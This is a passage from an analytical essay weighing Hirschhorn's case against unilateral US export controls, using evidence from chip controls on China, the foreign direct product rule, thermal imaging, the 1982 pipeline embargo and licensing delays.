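Critics of Hirschhorn's position can point to the controls on chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, without waiting for its allies. Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own restrictions on equipment the following year, while the members of Wassenaar have still not reached consensus on such controls. A government that restricts exports of something nobody else can supply may therefore do better to act first and recruit others afterwards.

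But in the months between the American and allied measures, Chinese companies could still buy from allied suppliers, much as Hirschhorn had warned. Lind and Mastanduno report that the companies used those months to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. They could not buy the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML, so they bought large numbers of the next best. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, used such machines to produce an AI chip for Huawei.

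The allies followed Washington partly because it put pressure on them. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", and that there were "hammers in the background". The main source of pressure was the foreign direct product rule. Export controls normally cover goods that leave a country or contain its parts. Under this rule, a foreign-made item can also need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology to produce it. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip with American machines, the US government can forbid the factory to sell it to a Chinese customer, even though the chip never enters the United States.

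The rule dates from 1959. It is especially powerful in this industry because almost every chipmaker in the world uses some American equipment or design software. The first Trump administration applied it to Huawei, and the Biden administration extended it to advanced chips and equipment for China more generally. In December 2024 officials widened it again, so that a tool could fall under US control if the plant that made it contained a single American chip. They initially exempted suppliers from Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had pledged similar controls, so an ally could avoid having the American rule applied to its companies by adopting its own restrictions.

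This is the most serious challenge to Hirschhorn's argument. He assumed that a foreign company could sell whatever its own government allowed, but the rule lets Washington stop some of those sales by itself. His 2019 testimony came before officials used the rule this way against China, so it doesn't show what he thinks of that use. His exception for "special circumstances" could cover a choke point like this one, but the exception would then include the most important export controls of the past decade.

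The rule also has limits that fit his argument. It works only while foreign companies depend on American technology, and it gives them a reason to stop depending on it. It also angers allies, who defied a similar use of American law in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. It has not produced full agreement on chips. Japan balked when Washington wanted to add chemicals, a major Japanese export. The Dutch government declined to intervene when American officials criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for its older machines. South Korean companies comply with the American rules, but Seoul had passed no controls of its own when Lind and Mastanduno wrote. Allies accepted limits on the most advanced equipment and resisted as the requests grew broader, which is roughly what one would expect from Hirschhorn's account of their motives.

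In 2026, more than three years after the United States acted first, legislators in Congress were still working to align American controls with those of partners. CSIS's *Talking Export Control Alignment, New 232s, and Trump's Budget Request* discusses one of several such efforts, a bill called the MATCH Act. Their continued work supports Hirschhorn's view that American controls need allied ones beside them, though it offers little evidence about the best way to get them.

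The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips extends the pressure to countries that mainly buy and host chips. Foreign data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The consequences it may consider include limiting imports from those countries, requiring new licences for chips, lowering the countries' status in the US export control system, and adding the foreign companies and people involved to the Entity List.

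The rule supports Hirschhorn's view in one respect. Even a control on a product that only American companies design depends on help from other governments, because American officials cannot police every data centre in Malaysia or Brazil. But the Trump administration is trying to get that help with threats, whereas Hirschhorn would have relied on a shared military purpose. It has also given those governments a reason to suspect a commercial motive, because the licence exemption in the five higher-risk countries covers American companies but not local ones. BIS may have good security reasons for trusting American companies more, but those reasons are unlikely to persuade a Malaysian data centre operator who loses business to one of them.

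## Costs to US industry and the growth of foreign suppliers

Hirschhorn worried that, in the longer run, tight controls would create new rivals to US companies. He told the Senate Banking Committee in 2019 that if the United States controls a technology too tightly by itself, there is "a good chance" that research and development, and eventually production, will move abroad. He reasoned that a company that cannot legally export a product from one country will probably develop it in another, and that investors will put their money there too.

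The growth of foreign suppliers is hard to reverse, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a French company needs $50 million a year in sales to justify building a sensor factory, but expects only $20 million because American companies dominate the market. If American licensing rules then block $40 million of foreign orders, the factory becomes worth building. Once it opens, the company will keep competing with American companies even if Washington relaxes the rules.

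Hirschhorn thought export controls might lead American companies to move their laboratories abroad, as clients told him in the 1990s they were doing. Foreign companies might also enter a market that American ones could not serve. New foreign companies are easier to count than relocated research, and his most detailed example of them was in thermal imaging.

### Thermal imaging

Thermal cameras form an image from the heat that objects give off, so they work in complete darkness. They were once mainly military because their detectors were expensive and had to be cooled to very low temperatures. Uncooled detectors, which work at room temperature, made the cameras cheap enough for firefighters, security companies and carmakers.

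In his October 2003 paper for the Army symposium, Hirschhorn called the United States the "unchallenged leader" in sensors but said a move of production abroad was "imminent". He wrote that foreign customers wanted more American sensors than the licensing system allowed, and that foreign manufacturers were rushing to meet the demand. Their products might not match American ones yet, he wrote, but they soon would. In 2019 he told the senators that his warning had proved correct, and that France, Israel and China, among others, now had robust thermal imaging industries.

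The Bureau of Industry and Security's survey of the American industry, *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2006), supports part of this. US exports of uncooled thermal imaging devices fell from $54.6 million in 2001 to $19.7 million in 2005, although this was a growing type of product. Exports from the whole imaging and sensor industry rose from $280 million to $462 million over the same years, so something specific to uncooled devices must have caused the fall. Manufacturers in seven countries, including France, Israel and China, were taking more of the commercial market. However, the figures start two years before Hirschhorn's paper, so he may have been partly describing a decline that had already begun.

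Other survey results count against the idea that research was leaving the country. American manufacturers raised research and development spending from $146 million to $249 million, and the industry added more than 3,000 jobs. American companies also still dominated the military market, where the State Department's stricter rules applied, so strict controls alone were not enough to produce strong foreign competitors. Foreign suppliers seem to have grown mainly where civilian customers abroad wanted a product and could not easily buy it from an American company.

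For its later *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked 45 American night vision companies to name their foreign competitors. They named 106 in 23 countries, including 11 in Israel and 8 in China. The French companies Sofradir and Thales were among the three they named most often. Of the companies surveyed, 44% bought some of their sensor components abroad. Exporters have an interest in pointing to foreign competition, and Hirschhorn was running BIS when it published the study. But a list of named companies is easy to check, and it shows that the industries he described existed.

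It is harder to show that American controls caused foreign suppliers to grow. In 2009 BIS dropped most licence requirements for lower-resolution uncooled cameras going to civilian buyers in the European Union and eight other countries. Sales of uncooled cameras jumped between 2009 and 2010, including sales inside the United States. Looser licensing could explain a rise in exports, but not the rise in domestic sales. BIS could not identify a single cause for the swings in the market, but thought the likely causes were the recession, growing competition, export controls and erratic military orders.

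Foreign governments also had their own reasons to support these industries. Armies that fight at night do not want to depend on another country for export licences. The post-1989 ban on military sales would have kept China's army from buying American cameras under any likely reform. Hirschhorn allowed for some of this, saying only that other countries "might have had less of an incentive" to build their own industries if Washington had been "a shade more reasonable". The evidence fits that modest claim fairly well. American controls probably made the foreign industries grow larger or develop sooner, especially in commercial products.

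Hirschhorn thought the loss of sales mattered less for security than the loss of information. When an American company sells a thermal camera, the government can ask who is buying it, attach conditions and send an officer to check on it later. Washington had "little or no visibility" of where foreign cameras went, he said, particularly those from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Among his examples, this point applies most fully to China, which had made no commitment to follow the group's rules. France is a member, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Israel, though not a member, had chosen to follow the rules and controlled these products.

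Washington was still loosening these controls two decades after his warning. In February 2024 BIS stopped requiring licences to export certain cameras to military buyers in a group of mostly allied countries, partly to help American exporters compete, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024). *Export Controls for Cameras Revised*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that manufacturers abroad, including in China, were by then selling such cameras widely, so the restrictions were hurting American companies unnecessarily.

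### Hirschhorn's other four industries

Hirschhorn said that very tight controls had also fostered foreign competition in machine tools and commercial space, but he gave the senators no figures for either. The machine tool example is doubtful because Japanese and French companies were already selling advanced machine tools by the early 1980s, as the Toshiba case showed. Both countries belonged to CoCom, so their companies formally faced much the same limits on sales to the Soviet bloc as American ones did. American companies may still have lost orders elsewhere because the US government was stricter or slower than Japan's, but showing this would require knowing which orders they lost and why.

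Hirschhorn said that encryption and computers "narrowly avoided this fate" because the government relaxed its controls once it realised that "the horse already was out of the barn". He meant to show that American companies lost ground where controls stayed tight and kept it where controls loosened. But if foreign suppliers already existed when the rules changed, American companies must have had other advantages to stay ahead. Computers also had an enormous civilian market at home, which thermal imaging did not, so the two industries might have fared differently under the same rules.

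Another argument for loosening controls on computers does not depend on how the controls affect American industry. In *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies study of export controls, an expert panel advised the government to stop controlling goods that companies made and shipped in such volumes that they had become "technological commodities", such as certain memory chips and some personal computers. The panel thought it was no longer practicable to control these goods at the source.

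Senator Mike Crapo asked Hirschhorn and Nova Daly whether there was any evidence that tight controls drive research or manufacturing abroad. Daly replied that he knew of "anecdotal evidence" that controls had cost American companies sales and led foreign competitors to expand. He called this "a historic consequence" of export controls in every country that has them, but thought it was sometimes worth bearing, when an adversary could put the technology to military use.

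Daly's word is still fair, because Hirschhorn's evidence was his own experience, what clients had told him and five industries he chose himself. He did not discuss any industry that stayed American despite tight controls, and without such cases nobody can tell how often controls have the effect he feared.

### The pipeline embargo and the 1987 estimate

The best-known example of lost business from this period came from the Siberian pipeline embargo. In 1982 the Reagan administration responded to the crisis in Poland by restricting equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Caterpillar had a contract to supply the Soviet Union with 200 pipelaying machines worth about $100 million. The administration lifted the sanctions that November, but Caterpillar could not win the business back. Hirsch (1987), in *Export Control Policy*, reported that Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market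 fell from 85% in 1978 to about 15% in 1984, and that its Japanese competitor Komatsu took most of the lost share.

Those figures overstate what the embargo did by itself, since the first dates from four years before it. Some of the fall may have come from the licensing delays that Hirschhorn also mentions. Komatsu already made such machines, so this is mainly a case of a buyer turning to an existing seller. But Caterpillar did not recover, which shows that the loss can outlast the control.

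General Electric's experience is closer to what Hirschhorn described. It regained its West European customers after the embargo, but its Italian and West German licensees, which made equipment to its designs, began to look for other suppliers in Europe or decided to develop their own. The embargo thus gave them a reason to compete with General Electric. Exporters also complained that buyers would avoid American suppliers in general because the US government might cancel a signed contract. Defenders of the embargo argued that it had helped to persuade West European governments to limit their dependence on Soviet gas.

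The National Academies panel estimated the direct short-run cost of all US controls in 1985 at about $9.3 billion, a figure it called "very conservative", and said that lost exports had eliminated 188,000 jobs. With wider effects, including reduced research, the estimate rose to $17.1 billion, or less than half of one per cent of that year's national output.

Richard Perle, who had recently left the Pentagon post responsible for export controls, called the study "rich in assertion, poor in evidence" and its finding of economic losses "complete rubbish". He was hardly neutral, because the panel had also accused his office of exceeding its authority. But even if the panel's estimate of $9.3 billion in losses was right, it is of limited use to Hirschhorn, because it covers all American controls, including those shared with allies, which the panel wanted to strengthen. It is also a short-run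 estimate, so it leaves out damage from foreign competitors that take years to grow.

The National Academies panel's policy advice anticipated much of what Hirschhorn told the senators 32 years later. The panel advised keeping a unilateral control only while the government negotiated a multilateral one, or for a limited time in rare national security cases. Officials would have to justify each unilateral control again every three years.

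### Slow licences

Licensing can also cost companies sales that the government does not want to prevent. Hirschhorn told FreightWaves that "your foreign competitors are going to beat you to it" if BIS cannot get harmless exports "licensed and out the door". He urged the agency not to make exporters wait two months for a licence. Foreign governments often require less paperwork. In 2012, European companies could ship most dual-use items, including thermal cameras, to other European countries and several close partners under a general authorisation and report the shipments afterwards.

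His remedy was more money for BIS. In the interview he said the $112 million budget he had left behind was probably $15 million to $20 million a year too small. In July 2019 he told the senators the budget was around $114 million and should be at least $130 million. By then the agency had taken on other work, including thousands of requests for exemption from the new steel and aluminium tariffs.

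Extra staff would help when applications wait because nobody has time to read them, but delays can have other causes. The 1987 panel found that in four years the Commerce and Defense departments had completed more than 20 reviews of foreign availability and preliminarily agreed to drop controls in only three. It blamed the Pentagon for using delay as a veto. In 2025 approvals nearly stopped again. That September, The Wire China reported that tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck, specialist staff were leaving, and export controls had taken second place to trade negotiations. A larger budget could replace the specialists but would not make political appointees decide applications they preferred to delay.

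### China's chip industry

The chip controls differ from Hirschhorn's examples in where they restrict sales. Controls on thermal cameras burdened sales to friendly countries, and new competitors grew up there. The October 2022 controls were aimed at China and left American companies free to sell advanced chips to most of the world, so they gave European and Japanese companies little new reason to design their own. American chip companies worry most about competition from China.

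The early cost to Nvidia, the largest American supplier, was smaller than one might expect. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, The Wire China reported, though China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster. But in April 2025 the company said it expected a $5.5 billion charge from new controls on its H20 chip. The makers of chipmaking equipment complained loudly about the controls, yet one person familiar with their lobbying said they had continued to do "a ton of business in China".

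Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a law review article from May 2025, warns that American chip companies that lose Chinese customers may have less to spend on the next generation of products, and so gradually lose the lead that the controls are meant to protect. These companies spend almost 19% of their revenue on research, compared with about 3% in industry generally. Nvidia's growth through 2024 suggests that this was not yet happening to the leading company, but a smaller one without booming sales elsewhere would be more vulnerable. Projections of the industry's losses from a complete cutoff from China range from about $83 billion to $1 trillion, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

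Chinese chipmakers have advanced with heavy state support. The government set up national chip funds of about $20 billion in 2014 and $27 billion in 2019, and later announced another of about $40 billion. Tax breaks and other subsidies may have added more than $50 billion. Much of the money was wasted. In 2020 some 22,000 Chinese firms registered as chip companies to qualify for subsidies, though many were in other businesses, such as seafood and online gambling. Even so, in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, probably with some American technology. American officials doubted that SMIC could make enough of these chips to meet Huawei's needs.

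The first of the funds predates the controls by eight years. This fits Alan Estevez's view that China had long planned to become self-sufficient better than it fits Hirschhorn's argument, which would blame the controls for this effort. China has also expanded its production of older chips, which the American controls do not cover. Steinfeld reports that China makes about 30% of the world's chips in one range of older designs and that forecasters expect its share to reach 46% within ten years. The controls cannot have forced China to make chips that it could still buy freely, although fear of future controls may have encouraged it.

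Some of the evidence from before 2022 doesn't support Estevez, however. In 2018, a few months after American penalties had brought ZTE close to bankruptcy, President Xi Jinping said that key technology was becoming harder to obtain and that this was forcing China towards self-reliance. His speech shows that China wanted self-sufficiency before the chip controls, but it doesn't show that China would have wanted it as much without any American controls.

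Steinfeld's best argument is that the controls forced many Chinese companies to try domestic suppliers. These companies had previously bought foreign equipment because it was better, whatever Beijing wanted. The switch gave Chinese suppliers customers and revenue that a subsidy alone might not have brought them. Huawei now buys from Chinese companies that could not previously have competed with American ones. This is close to the process Hirschhorn described, except that the new suppliers are in the country the controls were meant to hold back.

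Continued sales might not have prevented this. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, said that allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 gave China "a bridge" from its present shortage to its goal of self-reliance. If she is right, American chips help Chinese developers while Chinese chipmakers catch up, and the sales only delay Nvidia's loss of the market.

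Chinese companies' purchasing records could help show whether US export controls or China's own plans did more to shift purchases to Chinese suppliers. If the companies kept buying American equipment until a control stopped them, and then switched mainly for the restricted types, the controls probably caused much of the change. If they switched just as quickly for unrestricted types, China's own plans are the better explanation. Chinese buyers' behavior after the US government relaxes a control would also be evidence. If they return to Nvidia when they can, the controls were a large part of what had kept them away. If the Chinese government tells them to buy from Huawei anyway, lifting the controls will not win the market back.
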